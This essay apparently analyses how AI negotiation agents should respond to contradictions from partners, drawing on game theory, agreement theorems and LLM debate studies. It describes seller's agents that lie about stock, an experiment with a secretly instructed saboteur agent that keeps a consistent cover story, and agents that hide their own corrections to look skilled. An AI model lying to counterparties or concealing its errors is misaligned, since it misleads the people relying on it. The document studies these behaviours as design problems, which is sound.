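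| | Sellers' agents | Flagged within 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Liars | 50 | 30 |
| Honest | 950 | 316 |
| Total | 1,000 | 346 |

Only 30 of the 346 flagged agents are liars, so a buyer's agent that leaves at the first flag is wrong about the seller about 91 percent of the time.

The flag still raises the chance that the seller's agent is a liar from 5 to 9 percent, which might justify asking a question. For a flagged agent to have a 50 percent chance of being a liar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent per turn to about 0.16 percent. That may be possible in a formal protocol where software compares labelled statements about facts that can't change, but it would be hard to achieve with a detector that reads free text about a busy warehouse.

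The assumption that the detector flags 60 percent of liars is also generous. A liar that says "in stock" and sticks to it never contradicts itself. An abandonment rule catches only careless liars and those that another question forces to contradict themselves.

### What the threat deters

The rule might be worth having even if it often penalizes honest agents, provided that it deters others from lying. Let *V* be what the seller's agent expects to earn if the buyer's agent stays, and *W* what it expects to earn if it must start again with a new partner. A lie earns the seller's agent *g* now, but the buyer's agent detects it and leaves with probability *d*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one euro earned in the next round.

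An honest seller's agent can look forward to δ*V*. A lying one gets

*g* + δ[*dW* + (1 − *d*)*V*].

The lie does not pay if

*g* < *d*δ(*V* − *W*).

With *V* = 200 euros, *W* = 150, δ = 0.95 and *d* = 0.6, the right-hand side is 28.50 euros, so the threat to leave deters any lie that would earn less than that. If the seller's agent can find an equally good buyer at no cost, *W* equals *V* and the right-hand side is zero. The threat then does not deter any profitable lie, even if the detector is very good.

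False alarms weaken the threat further. If an honest agent also risks a flag in the same round, with probability *f*, then lying only raises the risk from *f* to *d*, and the condition becomes

*g* < (*d* − *f*)δ(*V* − *W*).

Ending the dialogue does little to deter contradiction if the detector flags nearly every dialogue, whether or not it contains one. In tests by Lewis and colleagues, the smallest model flagged 94.4 percent of contradictory dialogues and 87.6 percent of those without contradictions, a difference of only 6.8 percentage points.

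False alarms also make the relationship itself worth less. Suppose an honest seller's agent earns *v* in each round, and the buyer's agent wrongly leaves it with probability *f* per round. Then *V* = *v* + δ[(1 − *f*)*V* + *fW*], which gives

*V* − *W* = (*v* − (1 − δ)*W*) / (1 − δ(1 − *f*)).

With δ = 0.98, the denominator is 0.02 if there are no false alarms and about 0.04 if *f* is 2 percent. If *v* and *W* stay the same, this roughly halves *V* − *W*. An agent has little reason to restrain itself for a partner that will probably leave anyway.

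The threat of ending the dialogue works only if starting again would leave the seller's agent worse off. The agent might face a long search, an exit fee of the kind Sandholm and Lesser propose, or other buyers who have heard about the lie. In the simplest version of the rule, the buyer's agent tells nobody about the lie, which removes the last of these deterrents.

### When leaving is still worth it

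A small risk of a false alarm in each turn becomes a large one over a long dialogue. With a 2 percent risk per turn, independent from turn to turn, the chance that an honest agent reaches the end of the dialogue is as follows:

| Length of dialogue | Leave at first flag | Leave at second flag | Leave at third flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 50 turns | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 100 turns | 13% | 40% | 68% |

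Waiting for a second flag raises the chance that an honest 50-turn dialogue runs to its end from 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰) to 74 percent. This calculation assumes that false flags are independent, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. A detector that misinterprets "in stock" once will do so again, so the buyer's agent should count two flags about the same statement as one.

Waiting for a second flag also lets liars stay longer. In the example with 1,000 sellers' agents, if the 60 percent chance of flagging a liar is spread evenly over the 20 turns, only 22 percent of liars get two flags. About one in six agents with two flags is a liar, compared with one in eleven agents with at least one flag.

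Whether the buyer's agent should leave depends on the stakes as well as on these odds. Let *h* be what it gains from an honest partner, *l* what it loses to a liar, and *s* the cost of switching, including any work it would have to repeat. Let *p* be the share of liars among new partners and *q* the chance that the current one is a liar. Staying is worth (1 − *q*)*h* − *ql*, and leaving is worth (1 − *p*)*h* − *pl* − *s*. Leaving is better if

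(*q* − *p*)(*h* + *l*) > *s*.

With *p* at 5 percent and *q* at 8.7 percent, the buyer's agent should leave only if switching costs less than 3.7 percent of the difference in payoff between an honest partner and a liar. If it would gain 20 euros from an honest partner and lose 80 to a liar, it should pay no more than 3.70 euros to switch. If a liar could cost it 10,000 euros, it should pay up to about 370 euros. Leaving at the first flag can therefore make sense when the agent is about to make a large payment and another supplier is available, but it rarely does near the end of a long, cheap purchase.

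The rule depends on the switching costs of both sides. A low *s* makes it reasonable for the buyer's agent to leave, and a large *V* − *W* gives the seller's agent a reason to avoid contradicting itself. The rule works best where a buyer has many sellers to choose from and each seller has few buyers. Where both sides can switch freely, leaving protects the buyer's agent but does not deter the seller's.

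Ending the dialogue also protects only what the buyer's agent has not yet handed over. If the agent has already paid, leaving saves nothing, and the agent may lose its best chance of getting the part or a refund.

### Players who leave after a defection

Game theorists have studied leaving as a response to bad behaviour, mostly in versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player can leave a partner who defects and find another. Aktipis described one such strategy, Walk Away, in 2004. In her simulations, pairs of cooperators stay together and pairs with an exploiter break up, so exploiters spend more time alone. Cooperators can then earn more than exploiters, even though the only punishment is being left.

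*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) reduces this idea to its simplest form. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, and has fixed rules for whether to stay or leave after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects, which makes eight possible strategies. Two cooperators earn 3 each per period, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. The simulations had 400 players, and newcomers mostly copied strategies in proportion to how much those strategies earned.

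How much players cooperated depended on their expected lifetime. Below 8 periods, cooperation almost disappeared. Above 30 periods, it settled at a substantial level whatever strategy the population started with. At 20 periods, the population could end up in either state and sometimes moved between them. A longer life gives players more periods in which to earn 3 points with a reliable partner, a steady income that a player who keeps cheating and moving on never gets.

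Defectors persisted even though players could leave them. In the cooperative state, one of the two most common strategies was to cooperate and leave defectors. The other was to defect, stay with partners who tolerated it, and leave other defectors. In an earlier model from 2010, players could also answer defection with defection, as in tit-for-tat, but cooperation still depended mainly on leaving.

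Leaving also lets defectors escape punishment. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain why players who can leave won't all cooperate from the first round. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by *b*. If *b* = 3 and everyone cooperates from the start, each player earns 2 per round. A newcomer that defects against each partner once and then leaves earns 3 per round. In the terms used above, *W* is as good as *V*.

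The remedy is to make new relationships start badly. Suppose everyone defects in the first round with a new partner, cooperates from the second round on, and leaves any partner who defects after the first round. If chance also breaks up each pair with probability 0.2 per round, players who follow this rule average 1.6 per round. A player that always defects earns nothing in the first round and 3 in the second, if the pair lasts that long, and then has to start again with a new partner, so it averages about 1.33. The bad first round lowers the honest players' average by 0.4 per round, but it makes cheating less profitable than cooperating.

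Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray had found a related effect in 1996. In their model, strangers meet without knowing each other's past, and some of them care only about the present. Relationships begin with a testing phase of limited cooperation and deepen if both parties pass. Patient players have a reason to look after a good partner because anyone who leaves may meet a short-sighted player next. A buyer's agent can similarly start with a small order. This limits what a seller's agent can gain by lying, and means that one that loses a buyer must earn another's trust from the beginning.

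Graser and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies could evolve into almost any pattern of cooperating, defecting and leaving. Across the range of benefits and break-up rates they tried, average cooperation was 42 percent higher when players could leave than when they couldn't. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, which depends on the range.

They then compared leaving a defector with staying and defecting against it forever. When defectors are rare, staying contains them better, because leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else. As defectors become more common, leaving does better, because cooperators keep their good partners and defectors increasingly meet each other. When liars are rare, a buyer's agent that leaves without telling anyone creates the same problem, because the seller's agent moves on to the next buyer.

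### Forgiveness when mistakes happen

Most of these results assume that every defection is deliberate and that the partner sees it correctly. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber dropped that assumption in a 2012 experiment, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Subjects knew the error rate and saw the move that resulted from their partner's choice, but not the choice itself.

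Over eight rounds, the average length of an interaction, a partner that always tries to cooperate has only a 34 percent chance of never appearing to defect, much like the honest agent in a 50-turn dialogue. Where the benefits were large enough to sustain cooperation, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they let a first defection pass. Many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperation after punishing.

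Those players could not leave. Later simulations of the walk-away strategy added errors, and the strategy did worse as errors became more frequent. It also did worse in sparse populations, where a player that leaves waits longer for its next partner. Under these conditions, cooperators that never reacted to defection often outcompeted those that walked away. This fits the formula for the buyer's agent, in which errors lower *q* and scarce partners raise *s*.

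### How a contradiction differs from a defection

These results do not apply unchanged to contradictions. A defection harms the partner directly. When an agent falsely says an item is in stock, that statement does the harm, and the later contradiction reveals it. Punishing defection discourages the harm, but punishing contradiction, like charging a fee for corrections, also discourages agents from revealing the false statement.

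Ending a dialogue over a contradiction differs from punishing defection in the prisoner's dilemma because a liar can avoid the penalty by lying consistently, while a player can't avoid punishment by defecting consistently. A skilled questioner can also provoke a contradiction on purpose, but nobody can make a cooperator defect except through an error.

The evidence from games therefore applies better to broken promises than to contradictory statements of fact. If an agent announces one purchase and then makes another, as in the games over silicon and fiber, its partner can see the purchase and may lose points by it. Leaving in response is close to what Aktipis and the others modelled. For contradictory statements of fact, the games mainly support starting small and overlooking the first offence.

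### Explaining what cannot be true

An agent that hears something it can't believe can tell the speaker why. *Cooperative Replies to Unbelievable Assertions* (Nykänen, Eloranta and colleagues, 2011) describes ending the dialogue at once as one naive extreme and replying with everything one knows about the subject as the other.

In their example, Amy says she saw a three-toed woodpecker with a red forehead and a red rump. Bob is certain that this species has neither. Write *p* for "it was a three-toed woodpecker", *q* for "it had a red forehead" and *r* for "it had a red rump", so that Amy's statement φ is *p* ∧ *q* ∧ *r*. Bob looks for a reply θ that meets three conditions:

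- It follows from something he is certain of.
- It implies that φ is false.
- It uses only terms that occur in φ.

Logicians call such a statement an interpolant. Bob replies *p* → (¬*q* ∧ ¬*r*), meaning that if the bird was a three-toed woodpecker, it had neither a red forehead nor a red rump. He may also know that larks have neither marking, but he leaves larks out because Amy didn't mention them.

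Amy then asks herself what she would believe if Bob were right, and makes a new statement that takes all his replies so far into account. This continues until Bob hears something he could believe, or until his replies conflict with something Amy is certain of. In the second case, the dialogue fails. If Amy keeps to the original topic, the exchange must end after finitely many rounds. With three yes-or-no facts, it takes at most eight rounds, and the limit doubles with each additional fact.

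The protocol therefore allows the parties to break off, but only once they know what they disagree about. A buyer's agent could use the same method on a contradiction by taking its premises from the seller's record. It might reply that the part is not in stock, because the seller's agent said that parts in stock ship the same day and that this one can't ship until Thursday. An honest seller's agent learns from this reply which statement to correct.

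Explaining a contradiction can also show a liar what to change. Nykänen and colleagues assume that the parties cooperate, and their protocol looks for a statement that both could believe, whether or not it is true. A dishonest seller's agent could revise its story after each reply until it no longer contradicts what the buyer's agent knows. The buyer's agent should probably explain the conflict and then ask for evidence, without saying which answer would satisfy it.

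### Agreeing to disagree

Sometimes an explanation settles nothing because each side is certain of its own view. Lebbink, Witteman and Meyer, in *A Dialogue Game to Agree to Disagree about Inconsistent Information*, define when a party may propose to leave the matter there. Five conditions must hold:

- The speaker knows that it disagrees with the listener about the statement.
- The speaker knows that the listener knows this.
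- The speaker has already offered everything it believes that could have changed the listener's mind.
- As far as the speaker knows, the listener has done the same.
- The speaker has not made this proposal before.

In their example, a Sesame Street puppet called Tv wants to insure his Ferrari and says it is safe. The insurance agent doesn't believe it, and offers the rule that a Ferrari is never a safe car. Tv rejects the rule. Neither has anything left to offer, so the insurance agent proposes that they agree to disagree about whether the car is safe, and Tv accepts. Software generated all 177 dialogues that the protocol allows from this starting point, and they have three possible end states.

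Under the agreement, neither party may rely on the disputed statement in later reasoning, and decisions that already relied on it may need review. If a third agent later supplies the missing information, the parties should withdraw the agreement. Lebbink and colleagues leave retraction moves for future work, so their game doesn't yet allow this.

Agreeing to disagree doesn't directly resolve a contradiction, because a buyer's agent usually has no view of its own about the shelf, but it can resolve the quarrel that follows. Even if the two agents never agree on whether the 10:00 message was a lie, they can make a deal that doesn't depend on the answer, such as one in which the buyer pays only when the part arrives. This is harder for an insurer, which can hardly set a premium without deciding whether the car is safe.

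### Lowering trust by degrees

A contradiction can also count against a party without ending the dialogue. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this in repeated negotiations between five language-model agents. In each game, the agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on five issues with four options each. A deal needed the support of four agents. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. The others aimed for an agreement, though some held out for more than their minimum. The same five agents played 20 games in a row and carried only trust scores from one game to the next.

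One of the scoring methods adapts the beta reputation system, a standard formula from 2002. After each game, an agent reads the public record and counts every other agent's good and bad conduct. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions counts as good. An unexplained reversal counts as bad, such as saying "change X and I will accept" and then declaring Y essential too. Firmness and rejections alone do not count against an agent, and an explained compromise can count in its favour.

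Software turns the counts into a score. It multiplies the old totals of good evidence *P* and bad evidence *N* by 0.9, then adds the shares of good and bad conduct in the latest game. Trust is

(*P* + 1) / (*P* + *N* + 2),

which starts at 0.5. A party with five faultless games behind it has a score of 0.84. If the next game brings four good observations and one unexplained reversal, the score falls only to 0.82. If everything in that game counts as bad, it falls to 0.70, and after two more such games to 0.52. A single false alarm therefore costs an established partner almost nothing. A newcomer whose first game goes entirely badly drops to 0.33, so the method is harder on strangers.

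With two hard bargainers in the group, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and the scoring method. However, the beta method worked mostly by raising trust in the honest parties, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed at 0.42 to 0.51 because the agents recorded little bad conduct by it. The saboteur had instructions to keep its public explanations consistent with its cover story, so there would probably have been few contradictions to trigger an abandonment rule.

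Identifying the saboteur did not always lead to more agreements. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal in groups with one hard bargainer. The trust scores in the second and third rows come from the beta method.

| What the honest agents received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Trust scores | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Trust scores and advice on using them | 46.0 | 68.5 |
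| Random scores and the same advice | 33.5 | 55.5 |
| A fixed score of 0.5 and the same advice | 31.0 | 49.0 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, so most differences in the Gemini column are too small to interpret. The scores helped Grok agents only when they came with advice on how to use them. Sarker and colleagues confirmed this by giving Grok agents the advice along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. Agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 percent with the same scores.

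Many deals failed because an honest agent demanded too much. Every game had at least seven possible deals that all four honest parties could accept and could have passed without the saboteur. But a hard bargainer would reject such a proposal in the hope of a better one, the saboteur would reject it too, and the two votes defeated it. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 percent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores. The agent holding out usually knew who the saboteur was, but it almost never noticed that its own vote had become decisive.

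Lower trust can also do some of the same damage as leaving. Among offers that were better for them than no deal, the agents accepted 46 to 58 percent from parties they trusted and 19 to 42 percent from parties they distrusted. Under one scoring method, Gemini agents directed most of their distrust at honest parties who bargained hard. This harm is still easier to repair than a walkout, because a party's trust score can recover in later games.

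The study doesn't show how trust scores compare with leaving, because no agent could leave or shut another out. It also concentrates on two fairly weak models. When they reasoned before answering, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in about 95 percent of games without trust scores, so there was little left to improve.

### Leaving because the offer is bad

Negotiators also walk out for reasons that have nothing to do with honesty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench in which language models bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated party has a private limit, such as the lowest price it would accept. It can walk away only if a grace period has passed and the current offer is worse than that limit. If both hold and it has not accepted, it leaves with probability

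logistic(φ₀ + φ₁ × shortfall + φ₂ × time),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The further the offer falls short and the later it comes, the more likely the simulated party is to leave.

The simulated party responds to prices and timing, not contradictions, so a model could contradict itself in every message without causing that party to leave. Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in more than 90 percent of the cases where one was possible, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 52 percent. We can't tell from those results whether leaving over a contradiction would help or hurt.

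The trigger is still a better model for designers than the strict abandonment rule. A party that leaves because the offer is below its limit loses nothing by leaving and doesn't have to judge anyone's character. An agent can treat a contradiction the same way, by asking how it affects the value of the offer.

Suppose a part is worth 120 euros to the buyer. The seller's agent offers it for 90 euros, and a second supplier is certain to deliver it for 100. If the part arrives, the first offer gains the buyer 30 euros. If it doesn't, the delay costs 40. The seller's agent has said both "in stock" and "not in stock, but we'll have it by Friday", so the buyer's agent puts the chance of delivery at 60 percent. The first offer is then worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 2 euros, and the second supplier's is worth 20. The buyer's agent should switch even if it is sure the seller's agent is honest. But if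 a courier's booking number would raise the chance of delivery to 90 percent, the first offer would be worth 23 euros, so the buyer's agent should ask for one before ending the dialogue.

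## What is lost when agents cannot revise

Agents that hold different pieces of evidence can combine that evidence by changing their answers in response to each other. If one follows an abandonment rule, it may leave just as they come to agree.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current opinions are common knowledge, those opinions are identical, even if they rest on different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the opinions, both know that both know them, and so on. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how two people can reach that point by telling each other their probabilities and revising them after hearing the other's. If each could have received only finitely many different pieces of evidence, they always end up agreeing.

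### Agreement through a changed answer

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates the process with nine equally likely states. In a trade version, a machine has one of nine equally likely faults, and a new part would fix it only if the fault is number 3 or 4. The buyer's agent has run a test that shows which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the fault. The seller's agent has run a different test that does the same for the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Each agent knows how the other's test works but not its result. The actual fault is number 1, and the agents take turns stating the probability that the part would help.

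| Speaker | Probability | Reason | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent | 1/3 | The fault is 1, 2 or 3 | It isn't 7, 8 or 9, or the answer would be 0 |
| Seller's agent | 1/2 | The fault is 1, 2, 3 or 4 | The seller's test pointed to 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Buyer's agent | 1/3 | The fault is 1, 2 or 3 | It isn't 4 |
| Seller's agent | 1/3 | The fault is 1, 2 or 3 | The two agree |

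The buyer's second message gives the seller's agent the missing information, even though it repeats the first. If the buyer's test had pointed to faults 4 to 6, the buyer's agent would have worked out from the answer "1/2" that the fault was 4, and would have said 1. The buyer's agent instead repeats 1/3, so the seller's agent can rule out fault 4.

The seller's agent agrees by changing its answer from 1/2 to 1/3. A buyer's agent that treats the two answers as a contradiction ends the dialogue there, even though the seller's agent has just made its own sale less likely. The buyer's agent can no longer ask what would fix the machine.

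A ban on revision does more damage, because it takes the information out of even statements that nobody wanted to revise. The buyer's repeated "1/3" is informative only because the buyer's agent would have said something else if its test had come out differently. If the protocol held that agent to its first answer, the seller's agent would learn nothing from the repetition and have no reason to move from 1/2. With fault 4, the honest messages would be 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, and both agents would know that the part works. Under the ban, the agents would stay at 1/3 and 1/2.

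Several rounds can pass before either agent states a new opinion. In Liang's version, both agents speak at once, and they repeat 1/3 and 1/2 in the second round before one of them moves. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that for any number *n*, there is a case in which two agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for *n* − 1 steps and agree at the next. According to Liang, the number of steps is always smaller than the total number of possible test results on both sides, which is six here. A protocol that ended every apparent deadlock after two or three rounds would cut off some of these dialogues before the agents agreed.

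Such a revision can come from treating the other agent's opinion as evidence of what it saw, without any compromise. *Review: "We can't disagree forever"*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90 percent of the time or one that lands heads 10 percent of the time, and somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90 percent sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin infers that she saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and becomes about 94 percent sure. His change can't be a compromise, because they already agreed before she spoke.

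### What the result assumes

The agents must start from the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior. Suppose the seller's agent had always thought fault 3 four times as likely as any other. Once both agents know that the fault is 1, 2 or 3, the buyer's agent puts the chance that the part will help at 1/3, and the seller's agent puts it at 2/3. They still disagree, though neither can learn anything more from the other. *Learning under Diverse World Views* makes the general point that if priors can differ freely, there are few restrictions on where agents' opinions end up, even if each agent's model is otherwise correct.

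The agents must also report honestly. Suppose the fault is 5. The buyer's agent says 1/3, and the seller's agent, whose test pointed to faults 5 to 8, now knows that the part won't help. It says 1/2 anyway. The buyer's agent concludes that the fault must be 4 and buys a useless part, certain that it will work. One false message does more harm to the buyer's agent than it would to a partner that paid less attention, because the buyer's agent draws precise conclusions from each message.

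Finally, each agent must know what the other could have observed and must reason correctly about it. According to the GreaterWrong post, people who try this usually cannot work out what the other person's new probability implies. The post recommends sharing observations along with opinions, which helps even perfect reasoners. If Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, both put the chance that the dice match at 1/6, and they can repeat "1/6" forever. Once Alice says that she rolled a six, Bob knows whether the dice match.

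Cases like the dice are mathematically rare. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that with randomly chosen probabilities, stating opinions almost always leads in one step to the opinion that the two would have reached by pooling their evidence. This happens because nearly every observation then produces a slightly different probability, from which the listener can infer the observation. In the post's example of almost fair dice, a player who rolled a six says 17.0 percent, and one who rolled a five says 16.8. The result is less reassuring in practice because agents round, and someone who hears "about 17 percent" can't tell a five from a six.

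This is a good reason for a protocol to let agents exchange grounds as well as positions. In the machine example, the agents could have settled the question by each sending one message with its test result, and neither would have had to explain a changed answer.

### What a record of opinions can prove

In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) ask whether a conversation could contain reversals so strange that at least one speaker must be irrational. They consider a finite record of two people taking turns stating a probability. With one exception, every such record could be the start of a conversation between two honest people who share a prior and reason perfectly.

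An agent can be right to move from "probably not" to "probably" after hearing a single number. Suppose two agents are estimating the probability that a part will fix a fault. There are twelve equally likely faults, and the part would fix three of them. The first agent knows nothing more, so it is right to say 1/4. The second agent has ruled out eight of the other nine faults, so it says 3/4. When the first agent hears this, it is right to change its answer to 3/4.

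The proof extends this backwards, one message at a time. For each earlier statement, it adds possibilities that the listener could rule out but the speaker could not, and weights them so that the speaker would have given the stated probability whatever it had observed. The listener's next answer then rules them all out. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use this method to construct a conversation in which two people agree on 1/4 for four messages and then jump to 3/4.

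The exception is certainty. If one party gives a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree immediately, because a claim of certainty amounts to a claim of proof. If the other doesn't, one of them is irrational. An agent may be 99.9999 percent sure of something and later 99.9999 percent sure of the opposite, but it can't revise a probability of 100 percent.

The theorem shows only that some possible background would make sense of an erratic record. That background may be very unlikely, and a liar's record can fit an innocent background just as well. But the theorem does mean that a detector given only a series of opinions, without the evidence behind them, can't show that a party was unreasonable to change them. It also suggests a use for stated confidence. If a seller's agent says it is 90 percent sure the part is in stock, a later "no" is compatible with good reasoning throughout. If it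 says it is certain and the stock hasn't changed, the buyer's agent has much better grounds for complaint.

### Why agents hide what they learn

The penalties described in the previous section also give an honest agent a reason to hide its errors. With the figures used there, if a detector flagged 60 percent of honest corrections, each honest correction would cost the seller's agent 28.50 euros on average. The agent will leave an error uncorrected unless correcting it is worth more than that to the agent, or others are likely to discover later that it kept silent.

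The penalty also affects agents that never incur it. Suppose that in the machine example a buyer's agent whose test pointed to faults 4 to 6 would rather repeat "1/3" than be seen changing to 1. The seller's agent knows this, so a repeated "1/3" no longer rules out fault 4, and the seller's agent stays at 1/2 even when the buyer's agent's estimate really is still 1/3.

Such a penalty can arise without any protocol, because observers may take a change of answer as a sign of low skill. Suppose half of all sellers' agents are skilled. A skilled agent's first answer is right 90 percent of the time, and an unskilled agent's 60 percent. Both then receive evidence that always reveals the right answer, and they correct any mistake. A buyer's agent that sees no correction should raise its estimate of the probability that the seller's agent is skilled from 50 to 60 percent. If it sees a correction,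 it should lower that estimate to 20 percent, even though every correction here replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

A seller's agent that cares about this estimate will stick to its first answer. If all sellers' agents do this, a quarter of the final answers are wrong, whereas none would be if the agents corrected themselves honestly. The buyer's agent also doesn't learn which of them are skilled, since they all look consistent.

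Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole developed a richer version in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). In their model, a manager invests in a project over several periods, keeps receiving new private information about it, and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers have more precise information, so they depart boldly from the conventional view at the start, when they know much more than everyone else, and later need only small adjustments.

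Delivery forecasts show how this works. Suppose delivery times for a part average 20 days, with a standard deviation of 10, and two agents each receive two independent readings of the actual time for one order. The expert's readings have a typical error of 5 days and the novice's 10. If both agents weigh their evidence correctly, they change their forecasts by the following typical amounts (standard deviations):

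| | First forecast, compared with 20 days | Revision after the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8.9 days | 3.0 days |
| Novice | 7.1 days | 4.1 days |

Because a bold first forecast makes an agent look like an expert and a large revision makes it look like a novice, an agent that wants to look like an expert will exaggerate its first forecast and then revise it too little. This is worse than stubbornness alone, because the forecast it sticks to was exaggerated from the start.

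Prendergast and Stole's argument is theoretical. Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann tested the underlying idea in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), using a two-period model in which consistency signals skill and a laboratory experiment in which some people (principals) judged others (agents). The principals valued consistency, and the agents expected them to. In related experiments, people who had committed to an estimate made less use of later information. These experiments support the mechanism for people. A software agent has no pride to protect, but the company that sells it may care a great deal about its ratings and could train or instruct it to stay consistent.

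### When audiences forgive a reversal

A reversal is little evidence of skill or its absence if the speaker could not have known better. Suppose the stock database was wrong and every seller's agent that consulted it would have said "in stock". Skilled and unskilled agents would then make the same correction after the recount, so the buyer's estimate that the agent is skilled should stay at 50 percent. The seller's agent can therefore protect the seller's reputation by explaining that a recount prompted the correction, if the buyer's agent believes it.

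People do seem to judge this way. In survey experiments for *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had Americans read about a president who threatened to use force and then did not follow through. They judged him less harshly if he explained that new information had made backing down the right choice.

That is encouraging for a rule that lets a party retract if it gives reasons. But survey respondents have nothing at stake in a fictional crisis and cannot check what the president learned. A buyer's agent may be given invented excuses, so it should be as forgiving as those respondents only when it can verify the new information.

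### Language models that keep their answers

Some rigidity is unrelated to reputation. Agents in the silicon and fiber games often repeated an early plan that no longer helped them. Two studies of debate examined how readily language models change their first answers. The models rarely did so on questions of opinion, which is hard to call a fault. On logic puzzles they often changed their answers and did better as a result, but some kept wrong answers.

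*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) gave committees of two or three models 50 questions from international opinion surveys that have no officially correct answer, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three different GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from three developers. Each model first answered alone. The models then replied to each other for four turns in two-model debates and five in three-model debates. The instructions at each turn called for a friendly tone, a hostile tone or no particular tone. After every reply, the model also recorded how far it agreed with the other's message and which survey option it now chose, but its partners saw only the reply.

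Tone had a large effect on how often the models reported strong agreement but little effect on which option they chose. Depending on the committee, they reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of friendly replies and 9.5 to 19.3 percent of hostile ones. In 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons, a model's last recorded option was the same as its initial one.

Qian then privately instructed one model in 300 cases to argue against the other's central conclusion. The other model answered with qualified disagreement in 76 percent of these cases, compared with about 26 percent in the ordinary debates. It changed its option in 7.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent without the intervention.

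Models that changed their option had usually conceded a point first. When members of the GPT-5.6 committees reported strong agreement with a partner's objection, they switched every time. Members of the mixed committees switched in 55 percent of such cases. Each of these figures comes from at most 20 sampled turns. In one case, the partner had pointed out the usual reading of the survey question, which the model had overlooked. A model could also give up a reason and keep its conclusion. Inkling conceded that university is not a fundamental right but still completely disagreed that it matters more for boys.

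These models had little reason to revise because they had read the same question, had no private evidence, and often agreed from the start. Without any instruction about tone, 64.7 to 92.4 percent of replies expressed strong agreement. In the machine example, by contrast, each agent had run a test that the other had not. Qian draws a similar conclusion and recommends giving debating agents different information or tools instead of relying on different models to disagree, though the study doesn't test that advice.

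Researchers can read the probability that Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling assign to each possible answer. Before answering, Qwen gave the option it was about to choose an average probability of 45.9 percent, and Inkling gave its own 77.7 percent. By the first turn of the debate, when each model's answer was already in the text before it, these figures had risen to 93.0 and 98.7 percent. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, rather than to the debate. The models were asked for a single letter without reasoning first, so the readings may overstate the effect. Still, an agent whose probability rises from 46 to 93 percent because it has stated an answer is treating its own statement as evidence, and a protocol that asks for a position before the evidence is in will make this worse.

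When a question has a correct answer, we can tell whether an agent should have changed its mind. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (November 2025), Wu, Li and Li used logic puzzles in which every character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The models had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. In most teams, three models first assigned all the roles independently, then debated each character's role in turn and decided whether to change their own answers.

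Wu and colleagues found that models in the minority kept correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. A good reasoner should keep a correct answer against two opponents, so the fault lies in the wrong answers that survived. The gap between the two rates suggests a bias towards the model's first answer. But there are three roles, so a wrong minority could face a majority that was also wrong, and some models that failed to correct themselves may have had no correct answer to learn from.

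Models that were wrong along with the majority often stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4 percent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6 percent. These models may have been yielding to their teammates rather than being stubborn. Changes from a wrong majority answer to the right one were rare, but they were more strongly associated with a good final result than any other kind of change, especially in the larger puzzles.

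Most of the models were small, fast models from 2025, and current systems would probably solve far more of the puzzles alone. The teams gained a great deal when their models could change their answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that individual models solved completely before and after debate.

| Characters in the puzzle | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
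| 6 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

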